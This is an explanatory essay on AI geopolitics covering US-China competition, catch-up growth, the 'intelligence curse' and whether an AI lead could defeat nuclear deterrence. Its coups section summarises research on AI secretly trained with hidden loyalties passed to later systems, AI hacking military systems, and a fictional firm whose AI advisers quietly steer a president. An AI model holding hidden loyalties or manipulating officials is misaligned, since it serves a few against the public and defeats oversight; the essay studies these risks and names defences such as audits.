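Once a developer releases a model's weights, others can use the finished model, and nobody can recall it. They can't learn from the weights how to build the next one, and none of the 16 open releases that Mozilla examined came with a full account of its training data. The only effective way to keep the weights from spreading is not to publish them. The US government considered a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban would now keep little from China, because China's best open model is ahead of America's.

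Distillation means training a model on the answers of a better one. Developers try to prevent it by banning suspicious accounts, but in February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation because it may contribute a lot to Chinese models and seems relatively easy to stop. A successful crackdown would be a good test of how much Chinese companies depend on it.

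Researchers keep what they know when they change employers, whatever their contracts say. Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, became chief AI scientist at the Chinese company Tencent in 2025. The United States could try to keep such researchers by making it easier for them to stay, but stricter rules on foreign researchers might send more of them home.

Theft is the hardest channel to measure because successful thefts stay hidden. In January 2026, a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing secrets about the company's AI chips and supercomputers to benefit China. A thief who obtained a model's weights would get in one day what might otherwise take months to develop. Better security can block some theft.

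Chips are physical goods, so governments can restrict them more easily than ideas. The United States has limited sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has changed the rules several times. In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which is much stronger than the chips previously allowed there. Smuggling has also weakened the controls. The controls have probably helped preserve the large American lead in computing power, but they have not kept Chinese models more than several months behind. Trying to slow China by targeting individual companies would be no easier, because the country has dozens of strong AI developers (Gul, 2026, *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*).

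In October 2026 China proposed its own controls on exports of 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of them through websites and apps. It also exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases. The rules would therefore leave the main routes by which Chinese AI now reaches other countries largely open, though it is too early to judge their effect.

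### Does computing power decide the ranking?

Parrack estimates that America has a ninefold advantage in computing power, which would be very hard to overcome if compute alone determined who had the best model. But Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. An Nvidia H100, a chip that went on sale in 2022, can perform about 10^15 operations a second. At 40 percent of that speed, about 32,000 H100s could do 10^26 operations in three months. Several Chinese companies could probably assemble that much computing power.

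Epoch AI's estimates also suggest that compute is only part of the explanation. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scores about the same on Epoch's index as Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released six months earlier. By Epoch's estimates, Kimi took little more than 1 percent as much training compute. The compute estimate for Grok is speculative, and Moonshot may have saved compute by learning from other companies' models.

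*backslashN's Shortform* (2026) also called Anthropic's disclosure bad news for arms control agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, since a dangerous model might need less compute than inspectors were looking for. A commenter replied that the word "most" does not rule out Anthropic's strongest models having used more compute.

Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A laboratory needs chips for experiments as well as for the final training run. A follower can skip many of the leader's failed experiments, but a country that wants to overtake the leader has to run experiments of its own.

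Even if China had the same model as the United States, it could still have far less AI labour, because the United States could run about nine times as many copies.

### Power, factories and everyday use

China's advantages are in electricity and manufacturing, where the gaps are also large.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI computing power (China = 1) | About 9 | 1 |
| Electricity generated, 2024 | About 4,400 TWh | About 10,000 TWh |
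| Industrial robots installed, 2024 | About 34,000 | About 295,000 |
| People using generative AI, mid-2025 | 55% of adults under 65 | 37% of the population |

The electricity figures come from the think tank Ember and the robot figures from the International Federation of Robotics. The last row combines a survey by American economists with a count by China's official internet agency, so the two percentages are only roughly comparable.

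Many analysts think China is competing mainly on adoption and manufacturing. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes this to the limits on Chinese industry and the government's priorities. Official plans support this view, with China's State Council setting a target in August 2025 of more than 70 percent adoption for AI agents and smart devices by 2027, and 90 percent by 2030. But these are only goals, and the survey figures don't show that China was ahead in everyday use when it set them. China's lead in robots is much better established, and it would matter a great deal if growth came to depend on how fast factories could build more factories.

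Chinese models are also popular abroad. In August 2026, seven of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, were Chinese and had open weights, according to Mozilla. OpenRouter's figures exclude people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly, so they overstate China's share of all AI use.

Popular open-weight models may not earn their developers much money, since anyone can run them without paying. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, was earning more than $65 billion a year by August 2026. The newsletter Interconnects argues that many customers still pay for the best closed models because these keep making more valuable tasks possible. A lead of a few months can therefore produce a large income, which the leader can spend on the chips that rivals find hardest to obtain.

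## Who would receive the gains, abroad and at home?

A country can get the best AI models soon after their release and still fall far behind in income, because most of the gains come from putting AI to work in offices, farms and factories, and that takes longer. In 1800, before industrial technology had spread, income per person in Britain was about five times that in Mali. Today it is about 25 times. *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), an essay from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, examines how far AI could repeat this pattern.

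### How a delay becomes an income gap

Suppose AI raises growth in the richest countries, and poorer countries get the same boost ten years later. As with Kokotajlo's two accelerating cars, the same delay costs more as growth speeds up. Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, the technical note behind the essay, gives a formula for that cost. Once every country has the full boost, a country that got it late is poorer than it would otherwise have been by a factor of

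e^(B × D)

B is the boost to yearly growth, D is the delay in years and e is about 2.72. The table shows the factor for several combinations.

| Boost to yearly growth | 2-year delay | 5-year delay | 10-year delay | 15-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 1.02 | 1.05 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 5.7 points | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 16 points | 1.4 | 2.2 | 5 | 11 |

The first row is close to the extra growth that economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected from very capable AI. In the second row, machines take over half of the work people do now, and in the third, all of it.

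In the central case, AI raises growth in the leading economies from 2 to 18 percent over 15 years, and poorer countries adopt it ten years late. The income gap widens until year 25. The poorer group is the 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries other than China, because Latham-Proença counts China among the leaders. Their average income is now about $4,200 a year. By these equations, it would reach about $108,000 after 25 years if they adopted AI immediately, $22,000 if they adopted it ten years late, and $7,800 with ordinary growth and no AI.

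So late adopters would gain a great deal and still fall much further behind. A country that started ten times as rich as them would end up about 44 times as rich. The absolute gain may matter more for living standards, but a country's ability to resist a stronger one depends on how rich it is relative to that country.

Automation would reach poor countries later, partly because their workers earn less. A robot that costs $50,000 a year to own and run would save money in Seattle, where the worker it replaces costs $65,000, but not in Lilongwe, Malawi, where the worker costs $2,000. Poor countries also pay higher interest rates, have less reliable electricity and do more physical work, which AI will probably automate later than other work. If machines are ten times more expensive relative to workers in a poor country, and their cost halves every three years, the delay is about ten years. For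 comparison, poor countries got the internet, personal computers and mobile phones six to eight years after rich ones, and then used them less.

Falling machine costs speed up growth, but they also shorten the delay. If costs halved every 18 months instead, the ten years would become five, and the final factor would drop from 5 to 2.2. Latham-Proença accepts that a very fast transition fits poorly with a long delay. But the formula assumes that poor countries eventually get the whole boost, and many have never finished adopting earlier technologies.

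The model also leaves out trade, migration and foreign ownership of AI companies, and it assumes that robots can do nearly all physical work. If robots could not, poor countries with many young workers could specialise in the work that machines did badly. Coefficient Giving concedes that the argument would matter much less in that case.

This ten-year delay would occur even if the leader did not try to hold others back. If export restrictions added five years, the factor would rise from 5 to 11. Even a two-year delay would leave rich followers 27 percent poorer at the full boost.

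### Smaller estimates

*The Global Impact of AI*, by Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund (2025), estimates how much AI would add to each region's output over ten years. It finds a gap in the same direction but of a very different size.

| | Higher estimate | Lower estimate |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| European Union and Switzerland | 4.4% | 1.5% |
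| China | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Low-income countries | 2.7% | 0.9% |

A country's gains from AI depend on how many of its jobs AI can affect, how well prepared it is and whether it can get the technology. About 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies are highly exposed to AI, compared with 26 percent in low-income countries. China is well prepared but gains less than the United States because manufacturing makes up more of its economy. If restrictions halve the productivity gains of poorer countries other than China, the American gain is more than three times that of low-income countries. Better preparation narrows this gap but does not close it.

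Even in the higher estimate, American income would rise by only about 2.6 percent relative to income in low-income countries. Cerutti and colleagues assume AI raises American productivity by at most 4.3 percent in a decade. They disagree with Latham-Proença mostly about how much AI will do anywhere, and much less about which country gets it first.

*The Next Great Divergence*, from the United Nations Development Programme, warns that uneven adoption of AI could widen inequality between countries. Two in three people in some rich economies use AI, compared with about 5 percent in many low-income countries. Yet nearly 70 percent of the world's 1.2 billion AI users live in developing countries. Most of those users must live in middle-income countries, so prospects differ widely among developing countries.

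A country might also lack the most valuable kind of AI, either because its own laws forbid it or because the leader will not sell it. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), an earlier RAND study, gives some idea of how much growth that country would lose. It compares one economy under two sets of rules. In "Tool World", AI only assists people, while in "Agent World", AI agents do whole jobs by themselves and their number grows as chips get cheaper. Across 1,000 simulations of the years 2025 to 2045, growth averaged 2 percent a year in Tool World and 5.8 percent in Agent World, and Agent World's output ended up 3.55 times as large on average.

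A few explosive runs pull that average up. At the median growth rates, 2 percent in Tool World and 4.6 percent in Agent World, Agent World would be only about 65 percent richer after 20 years. Sytsma also finds that partial adoption brings much less growth. In runs where agents made up at least 90 percent of researchers, growth was at least 25 percentage points faster by 2045, and a country that adopted agents cautiously would miss that gain. The study does not model two countries, so it leaves out how a Tool World country could benefit from trading with an Agent World neighbour or copying it.

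### What other countries could still sell

A leading country that puts its income into chips, power plants and factories has to buy some of what it needs from other countries, at least at first. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI’s Economic Winners* describes the main suppliers.

| Supplier | What it can sell |
|---|---|
| Taiwan | Most of the world's advanced chips |
| Netherlands | ASML's machines for making those chips, which no other company produces |
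| Japan | About 90 percent of two materials that chipmakers need |
| Gulf states | Energy, land for data centres and helium |
| China | Rare earths and other minerals |
| India | Large amounts of data |

The harder a supplier is to replace, the more it could charge. ASML has no competitor, but many countries could offer data, land and hospitals to test new drugs, so a leader could choose the cheapest. Replacing a supplier can take years. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC has raised its planned investment in Arizona to $165 billion, yet the United States is expected to make only about 28 percent of leading chips by 2032. AI that sped up engineering would shorten that time, so suppliers probably have the most bargaining power early in the race.

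A supplier can also lose its market through no fault of its own. During the 2026 war with Iran, Iranian attempts to close the Strait of Hormuz raised energy prices and threatened helium supplies from Qatar.

Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment thinks middle powers should build on strengths like these. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he points out that AI may design a cure for cancer, but someone will still have to test the drug and build the plant that makes it. European countries, Japan and South Korea already have the factories, and American AI companies want their industrial data and expertise. If those industries become part of the American supply chain, the United States and these countries will depend on each other.

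Leicht also suggests trading "compute for access". A country helps an AI company build a large data centre quickly, and in return the company promises local customers the same models it sells to Americans. Big data centres typically take 18 to 24 months to build, so an offer of a gigawatt within one or two years would be attractive. He would have countries make these deals with companies instead of the US government, because a company that depends on a foreign data centre has a reason to lobby Washington for the host country.

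The weakness of these deals is that Washington can overrule the company. Leicht gives the example of a technology agreement with Britain, in which American negotiators later brought up food standards. Tom Reed, the interviewer, cited a report in *Wired* that the US government had restricted Anthropic's Fable model partly because the company had given a South Korean firm access to another one. Leicht replied that his deals protect ordinary commercial access and are not meant for security emergencies. But a government that wanted to outgrow every rival would have a reason to restrict ordinary commercial access too, and the contract would then offer little protection.

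Middle powers could instead build their own frontier model, which Leicht estimates would cost a coalition about $500 billion over four years. They could afford it, but he doubts that any treasury would pay for a project that has no clear customers and that the United States might pressure them to abandon. A cheaper model that stayed four months behind would not help if the leader used that time to pull further ahead. He sees every cheaper strategy as a bet, for instance that the United States will remain a reliable partner or that the best models will become a commodity.

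The poorest countries have less to offer. Many countries became richer by exporting goods made with cheap labour. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) reports on an IMF workshop whose participants feared that robots would bring this manufacturing back to rich countries. They also expected investment to leave countries with poor infrastructure, and rich countries to admit fewer migrant workers. Demand for minerals might rise, but heavily automated mines would pay little in local wages.

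### From wages to ownership

Most people in the leading country live on wages, so they could miss out too. In the model that Latham-Proença uses, workers' share of national income equals the share of tasks they still do. If that share falls from 60 to 10 percent, output has to grow sixfold to keep total wages where they were. If machines do everything, wages disappear however rich the country becomes, and all income goes to the owners of AI, chips, energy and land.

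Wages need not fall this way. If a few human tasks remain essential and hard to replace, as in Jones and Tonetti's model, the people who can do them might become very well paid. In one model presented at the IMF workshop, wages rise at first and then fall as displaced workers crowd into physical jobs. So far the effects are small. The Council on Foreign Relations cites research from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, which found that American employment had grown by about 2.5 percent since ChatGPT's release in late 2022 but had fallen by 1 percent in the tenth of sectors most exposed to AI.

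Investors also own shares in foreign companies. Norway's oil fund owns about 1.5 percent of the world's listed shares, so Norwegians would receive part of the profits of American AI companies even if Norway built no AI. A country could fall behind in AI and still earn a good income from it, as long as the leading country's government let companies pay dividends to foreign shareholders.

### When a government no longer needs its citizens

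Governments have selfish reasons to look after their people. Healthy, educated citizens do more productive work and pay more tax, and contented ones are less likely to rebel. Hadshar (2025) argues in *Extreme power concentration* that governments would lose much of this incentive if AI companies supplied most of their revenue. This would be a large change for the United States, where individual income and payroll taxes provide more than four fifths of federal revenue.

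Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine named this problem "the intelligence curse" in a series of essays in 2025, after the resource curse that affects many countries rich in oil. Rulers have often granted rights to groups whose taxes or military service they needed. A government funded by oil does not have to bargain with taxpayers or educate a workforce, and it can use the oil money to pay its supporters and police. AI could make a government even less dependent on people, because it could also replace soldiers and officials.

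Norway is the usual counterexample. It was a stable democracy before it found oil, and it saved much of the oil money for its citizens. A democracy that led in AI would likewise start with elections, courts and a free press, and even a modest tax on its vastly larger economy would pay for comfortable incomes. But people who live on government payments cannot go on strike, and a later government might cut the payments. Their remaining power would be the vote. Hadshar worries that events could move too fast for elections to have much influence, and that lobbying and misinformation could distort them.

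AI also differs from oil because the companies that produce it can give advice through it. Hadshar illustrates this with a fictional firm, Apex AI, that gets three of the nine seats on a US government council and supplies the council's AI advisers. The advisers quietly favour the firm. When the president tries to block a merger, they warn that China will overtake the United States, and the proposal fails. Apex's executives eventually have enough power to seize control openly but never need to.

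### How a small group could take power

Seizing a government normally requires the cooperation of many people, any of whom might refuse or talk. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Hadshar wrote with Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden, argues that AI could remove this protection by doing their work. Hadshar's later profile describes several ways in which a small group might gain control of a country's military AI:

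- A head of state could have the systems trained to obey him personally instead of the law.
- Company leaders, officials or foreign agents could secretly train AI to serve them, and that AI could pass the hidden loyalty on to later systems.
- A group with much better AI than everyone else could hack military systems, then disable them or use them itself.

A group with a large enough lead in AI might not need the military. It could use superhuman strategy and persuasion to make others give up power, or it could secretly build its own armed force.

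Mature democracies almost never suffer coups, and armed forces have strong reasons to test their weapons carefully. Most powerful people would also lose from someone else's coup and would try to stop it. Hadshar replies that rivalry with another country could rush the testing, and that a few battalions have sometimes taken power by persuading the rest of the army to stay out. She considers audits for hidden loyalties and better security inside AI companies practical defences. If competition between companies remained strong, people trying to prevent a coup would also have access to capable AI.

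A flawed chain of command seems the most plausible of these routes, because it requires only that someone already in office give the order and nobody block it. A hidden loyalty would have to survive testing by people looking for it.

These dangers are harder to dismiss in the scenario where one country wins, because that scenario requires reliably obedient AI, which is what someone planning a coup would want. Hadshar accepts that someone who took over one government would still be far from making every important decision in the world. They would be much closer if that government already controlled most of the world's output.

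### How domestic politics affects the race

When a country reinvests most of its income, its citizens consume less for years, about four in the earlier toy example. If voters cut Country A's reinvestment rate from 60 to 40 percent, A would take 12.6 years instead of 6.6 to pass half of world output. If copying also halved A's advantage every five years, A would level off at 38 percent of world output instead of 53.

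Companies would push in the same direction by demanding the right to sell their technology abroad, and those sales would speed up copying. A small ruling group could resist both kinds of pressure more easily than an elected government. China invests about 40 percent of its output, roughly twice the American share, which suggests that political systems affect how much a country reinvests.

But dictators also have to spend money on rewarding supporters and watching for domestic rivals, and nobody may dare to tell them that an investment has failed. Elected governments can also demand sacrifices when voters are frightened enough, as they did in the Second World War. So the leading country could remain a democracy and still reinvest heavily, but it would probably have to keep its citizens convinced that a rival country was close behind.

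High reinvestment might not require government pressure. The 18 percent growth rate in the central case of Latham-Proença's model comes from Korinek and Suh's scenario for a fully automated economy, in which households choose to invest 56 percent of output because returns are high. Concentrated ownership could also keep reinvestment high, since very rich people consume only a small part of their income. But households in every fully automated economy would have the same incentive to invest, so saving would give the leader an advantage only while its rivals lacked the technology.

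### Proposals to share the gains

Sharing would get cheaper as the leading economies grew, though whether anyone would pay is a political question. Doubling average income in developing countries outside China would take about 26 percent of everyone else's output today. After 25 years in Latham-Proença's central case, doubling it would take only about 6 percent, even though incomes there would already be five times today's level.

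The best-known proposal is the windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published in 2020. An AI company would promise to give away part of any profits above a threshold such as 1 percent of world output, currently about $1.1 trillion a year. The promise would cost little to make, because few companies expect to earn that much.

By the end of 2025, none of the leading AI companies had adopted the clause. OpenAI had tried something similar in 2019, when it capped its investors' returns and promised everything above the cap to its nonprofit parent. When it restructured in October 2025, it dropped the caps and gave the nonprofit a stake of about 26 percent instead. That stake has value at any level of success, but the nonprofit would get about a quarter of a windfall instead of nearly all of it.

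A windfall clause would also work badly against a company that reinvests its gains. Such a company could spend its income on research and computing and report little profit for years while its power grew, delaying the payments. By the time they were due, it might be strong enough to refuse, or its government might have taken it over.

Governments could tax the gains instead. Barhoumi and colleagues describe a workshop, designed with help from experts at the Windfall Trust, where participants discussed taxing capital more heavily and no longer tying social insurance to employment. The participants thought governments might have to consider a universal basic income in extreme cases. Policies like these would help citizens of the leading country but no one else.

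The workshop also called for international cooperation on taxation, but that cooperation has recently weakened. In June 2025 the other members of the G7 agreed to exempt American multinationals from the main rules of the 15 percent global minimum tax, after the United States threatened to retaliate.

Coefficient Giving would rather help poor countries adopt AI sooner. By its own method of valuing income and lives, each year cut from the delay in adoption would do as much good as saving 115 million lives. This is a reason to look for policies that would shorten the delay, but the essay leaves specific policies to a later article.

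Shares in the leader's companies might work better than promises to share profits. If other countries owned 10 percent of the leader's machines, and the leader reinvested everything those machines earned, the value of their holding would grow as fast as the stock of machines. But they would still depend on the leader to honour their ownership. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, and a country that dominated the world economy could similarly freeze anyone's shares.

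## When would an economic lead become military dominance?

A country that dominated the world economy could freeze its rivals' assets and make them poorer, but might still be unable to make them disarm or give up territory. The United States and South Korea together produce about 1,000 times as much as North Korea, far more than the hundredfold gap in Sytsma's simulations. Yet they have little power to make it do anything it strongly opposes, as Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told 80,000 Hours. North Korea has nuclear weapons, and nobody can be sure of destroying them all.

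### From better AI to control over other countries

To control another country by force, the leader in AI would have to turn better models into useful weapons, build them in large numbers, train its forces to use them, and make a threat that the other government believed. It could fail at any of these steps.

A very capable model may have few military uses at first. It has to do a specific task that an army needs, and do it more cheaply than the alternatives. Even a brilliant weapon design still has to be manufactured. In his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, the political scientist James Fearon gives the example of drone swarms. If AGI worked out how to make swarms extremely effective, people with often conflicting interests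 would still have to settle thousands of details about how to produce and use them. China's lead in industrial robots also suggests that the country with the best AI may not be the one that can build fastest.

Armed forces can be slow to adopt what the factories make. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, compares a military that cannot absorb AI to someone at a feast with their jaw wired shut. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues quote him in *AI and International Security* (2026), a paper from OpenAI, and suggest measuring how quickly each country could redirect its computing power in an emergency. A country with fewer chips but tighter government control over them might have more computing power available in a crisis.

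Finally, the other government has to believe the threat. The leading country can't frighten rivals with a weapon they don't know about, but demonstrating it helps them work out how to counter it. Even if the other government believes the threat, military superiority may not make it obey. The United States lost the wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan despite having far better technology than its opponents.

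Force is also only one way to gain power from AGI. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), written by Jacob Stokes for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, lists five mechanisms that could shift the balance between the United States and China:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- influence over the world's information
- new military capabilities
- misaligned AI or loss of control on a large scale
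- the political effects that follow from AGI

Stokes concludes that building AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because a country would still have to convert the technology into wealth, power and influence, and might not always succeed. Some of the mechanisms could also work against the leader. If it lost control of its AI, it might lose its army too, and mass unemployment could divide the country politically. Fearon doubts that AI propaganda would make most people believe whatever the AI's owner wanted. He thinks they would more likely stop trusting anyone, which might weaken a rival without making it obey.

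### The case for dominance

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the best-known case that a lead would become military dominance in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He starts from the Gulf War of 1991, when Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition had no advantage in numbers, but its technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. It won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

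Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of one to three years might therefore give a country as decisive an advantage as the US-led coalition had over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. He also expects robot factories to build millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones.

The comparison shows how much a technological lead can matter between conventional armies. But the coalition had spent years building its weapons and training with them. A country that did 30 years of research in three would have the designs, but only three years to build the weapons and learn to use them. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. And even after its defeat, Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another 12 years.

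Katzke and Futerman say a decisive military advantage would require both a sudden leap in capability and the power to defeat nuclear deterrents. A lead that compounded for years might make the leap unnecessary, but the leader would still face its rivals' nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could overcome those weapons by finding hidden missiles, sabotaging them with tiny drones and shooting down any that survived.

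### Why a few warheads may be enough

Before nuclear weapons, an invader usually had to defeat a country's army before destroying its cities, so wealth and population mattered a great deal. Fearon compares those wars to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. A country losing on the battlefield can still accept more risk, and it probably cares more about surviving than the attacker cares about conquering it.

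Suppose a follower has a hundredth of the leader's income. Conquering it would add at most 1 percent to the leader's income, but losing an area like greater New York, which produces about 8 percent of American output, would cost eight times as much. Even a leader that cared only about money should attack only if its chance of losing such an area was below one in eight. A leader that also cared about millions of deaths would accept only a much lower risk. As the income gap widens, the follower becomes less worth conquering, though the leader might still attack to remove a future threat.

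An attacker would struggle to get good odds of success, because it has to destroy almost every launcher. The next table gives the chance that no launcher survives an attack, assuming that each is equally likely to be destroyed, independently of the others.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | 20 launchers | 100 launchers | 300 launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |
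| 99% | 82% | 37% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 74% |

If each launcher carried one missile, a missile defence that stopped nine out of ten surviving missiles would move an attacker from the second row to the third. In practice, one launcher's survival is not independent of another's. For example, if the attacker lost track of one submarine, all of its missiles would survive.

This arithmetic matters less to those who think a leader might accept some damage. Most academic theorists hold that destroying 90 percent of Russia's or China's arsenal would achieve little, because the rest could still devastate the United States. But American policy has long aimed to limit the damage, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. Even so, the follower would keep some power to deter, because few governments would give up two cities for a modest gain.

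### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Missile submarines are the hardest part of an arsenal to find. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly listen for them, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could combine faint evidence from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that radar satellites could spot the wakes of moving submarines, and that satellites with lasers could detect even stationary ones as deep as 200 metres in clear weather. Satellites would only glimpse the submarines, so underwater drones would have to follow each one.

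An attacker would need to track all of the defender's submarines at once, because a single submarine can carry up to 200 warheads. The defender could jam the sensors, use decoys that play recorded submarine noise, or keep its submarines in guarded waters. Fearon relays a suggestion that Russia could hide its submarines in Lake Baikal and the United States could hide its own in Lake Superior. But defenders sometimes react slowly. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was at times quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, though never good enough to be sure of destroying them all.

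Most recent studies expect submarines to remain safe for now. Sanchez, in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined AI, quantum sensors, satellites and advanced acoustics, and found that only AI-assisted sonar really improved detection, and only by a small amount. Stefanick (2025) expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. But *Transparent Oceans?* (2020) warned that submarines might become impossible to hide by the 2050s.

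Those dates depend on how fast research moves. Pruet and colleagues imagine that AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold from 2030. The technology that *Transparent Oceans?* expected by the 2050s could then exist by about 2033, if research were the only obstacle. By 2040 the science would have advanced by a century, before the last of the US Navy's 12 planned Columbia-class submarines had made its first deployment. But an attacker would still have to build the sensors and spread them across the oceans, where its rivals could see and sabotage them.

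Mobile launchers, the large trucks that carry some Russian and Chinese missiles, are probably more vulnerable. Satellites already collect more images than human analysts can examine, and AI is well suited to finding a known type of vehicle in them. Radar satellites work even at night and through cloud. The attacker would only need to narrow a launcher's position to an area small enough to bombard with nuclear warheads. But the defender could still use tunnels, netting, decoys or faster trucks, none of which requires AI as good as the attacker's.

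### Can a rich country buy a missile defence?

A long-range missile travels at about 20 times the speed of sound and takes less than 30 minutes to get between Russia or China and the United States. In that time, defenders have to find it, tell it apart from its decoys and hit it. Aschenbrenner points to Israel and its allies, who said they had intercepted 99 percent of about 300 Iranian missiles and drones in 2024. But more than half were slow drones, and Israel is a small country to defend.

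The American missile-defence plans that Winter-Levy describes would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not Russia's. The yearly cost, about $175 billion, is more than five times North Korea's annual output but only about 0.6 percent of America's. A rich enough leader could therefore afford to spend far more on defence than a poor follower.

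Pimpale measures this with the cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side has to spend to cancel out each dollar the other spends. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender loses a contest between equally rich countries. He argues that AI could reverse the ratio by automating the engineering and paperwork that make military hardware expensive, for example by cutting the cost of an interceptor to $100,000.

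That example assumes costs fall a hundredfold, but he forecasts only a tenfold fall by the mid-2030s, which would make the interceptor only as cheap as the missile. Even a tenfold fall may be optimistic. At the two rocket companies he examines, research and administration make up 49 to 69 percent of spending. If AI did all of that work at no cost, total costs would fall only by a factor of two or three, unless manufacturing and components also became much cheaper.

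However, a leader with a hundred times its rival's income would not need a favourable ratio. If the follower spent 5 percent of its income on missiles, the leader could spend ten times as much on interceptors with half a percent of its own income. An unfavourable ratio protects a near-equal such as China much better than it protects a poor country.

A poor country would have to defeat the missile defence in other ways. It could use missiles that change course unpredictably, attack the defences directly or avoid missiles altogether. Russia is developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, partly in response to American missile defence. Fearon suggests that a country could even smuggle small bombs into its rival's cities, as traffickers smuggle drugs. The leading country could therefore spend huge sums on interceptors and still not know whether it was safe.

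### Attacks on command systems

An attacker might instead stop the order to retaliate from reaching the missiles. In the United States that order depends on more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars, command posts and radio links. AI is already good at finding flaws in software, so this may be its greatest threat to deterrence. But the attacker would have to defeat its rival's best-protected networks, and some command bunkers are 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit.

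A successful cyberattack would probably only delay retaliation. The missiles would still exist, so the attacker would have to destroy them before its rival restored contact with its forces. Some countries have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that the commander opens if Britain appears to have been destroyed. The letter may order a strike. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to help its forces retaliate after an attack on Moscow, though accounts differ on how automatic it was.

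*Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) suggests that a frightened country might give more officers the power to launch, or set its missiles to fire unless someone regularly cancelled the order. Both measures would strengthen deterrence by helping the country retaliate after losing its leaders, but they would also raise the risk of an accidental war.

### Would a leader trust its own advantage?

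Nobody can rehearse a simultaneous attack on every submarine, launcher and command post. The leading country could simulate one, but the simulation would depend on what it knew about its rival's best-kept secrets. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official who spoke to 80,000 Hours alongside Winter-Levy, asks whether a president would believe an AI system that claimed to have found every Chinese nuclear weapon. Acting on that claim would mean ordering hundreds or thousands of nuclear strikes.

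Leaders can also trust AI too much. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes how people often overrate a technology when it is new and underrate it later, once it works. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American missile attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm, but someone who trusted the system more might have passed the warning on. A government that trusted its AI too much might attack even though its rival could still retaliate.

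This is one source of disagreement among the contributors to the RAND collection. Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to allow either a reliable disarming strike or a near-perfect defence, so getting it first matters less than many people fear. Karl Mueller replies, in effect, that governments act on what they believe, so a false belief that a rival is about to gain such a capability could start a war. Miles Brundage thinks fast competition is dangerous in itself, while Sarah Kreps worries more about a long period when nobody knows what anyone else can do, so she thinks a faster and more open race might be safer.

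Fearon's argument is strongest when the defender has time to adapt. An economic leader would need several years to cover the oceans in sensors or build thousands of interceptors, and its rivals would see it happening. But they might not notice a sudden improvement in how AI reads existing satellite images. Winter-Levy accepts that very fast progress in AI could leave one side vulnerable for a time before it could respond. Even then, he expects the attacker's armed forces to need time to test the new capability and change their plans.

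The leader would also have more than one nuclear rival. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* defines a decisive strategic advantage as the ability to disable all other countries' nuclear arsenals at once without suffering unacceptable damage. If the United States could disarm only China, it would still face Russia, which would have strong reason to put its forces on alert.

### What a leader could do without disarming anyone

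Only nine countries have nuclear weapons. The rest rely on their own conventional forces, on allies or on the restraint of stronger countries. A nuclear ally's protection is less reliable if the ally would have to risk its own cities to provide it, and worthless if the ally is the country making the threats. A country with an economic lead could therefore gain military dominance over most other countries long before it could threaten China or Russia.

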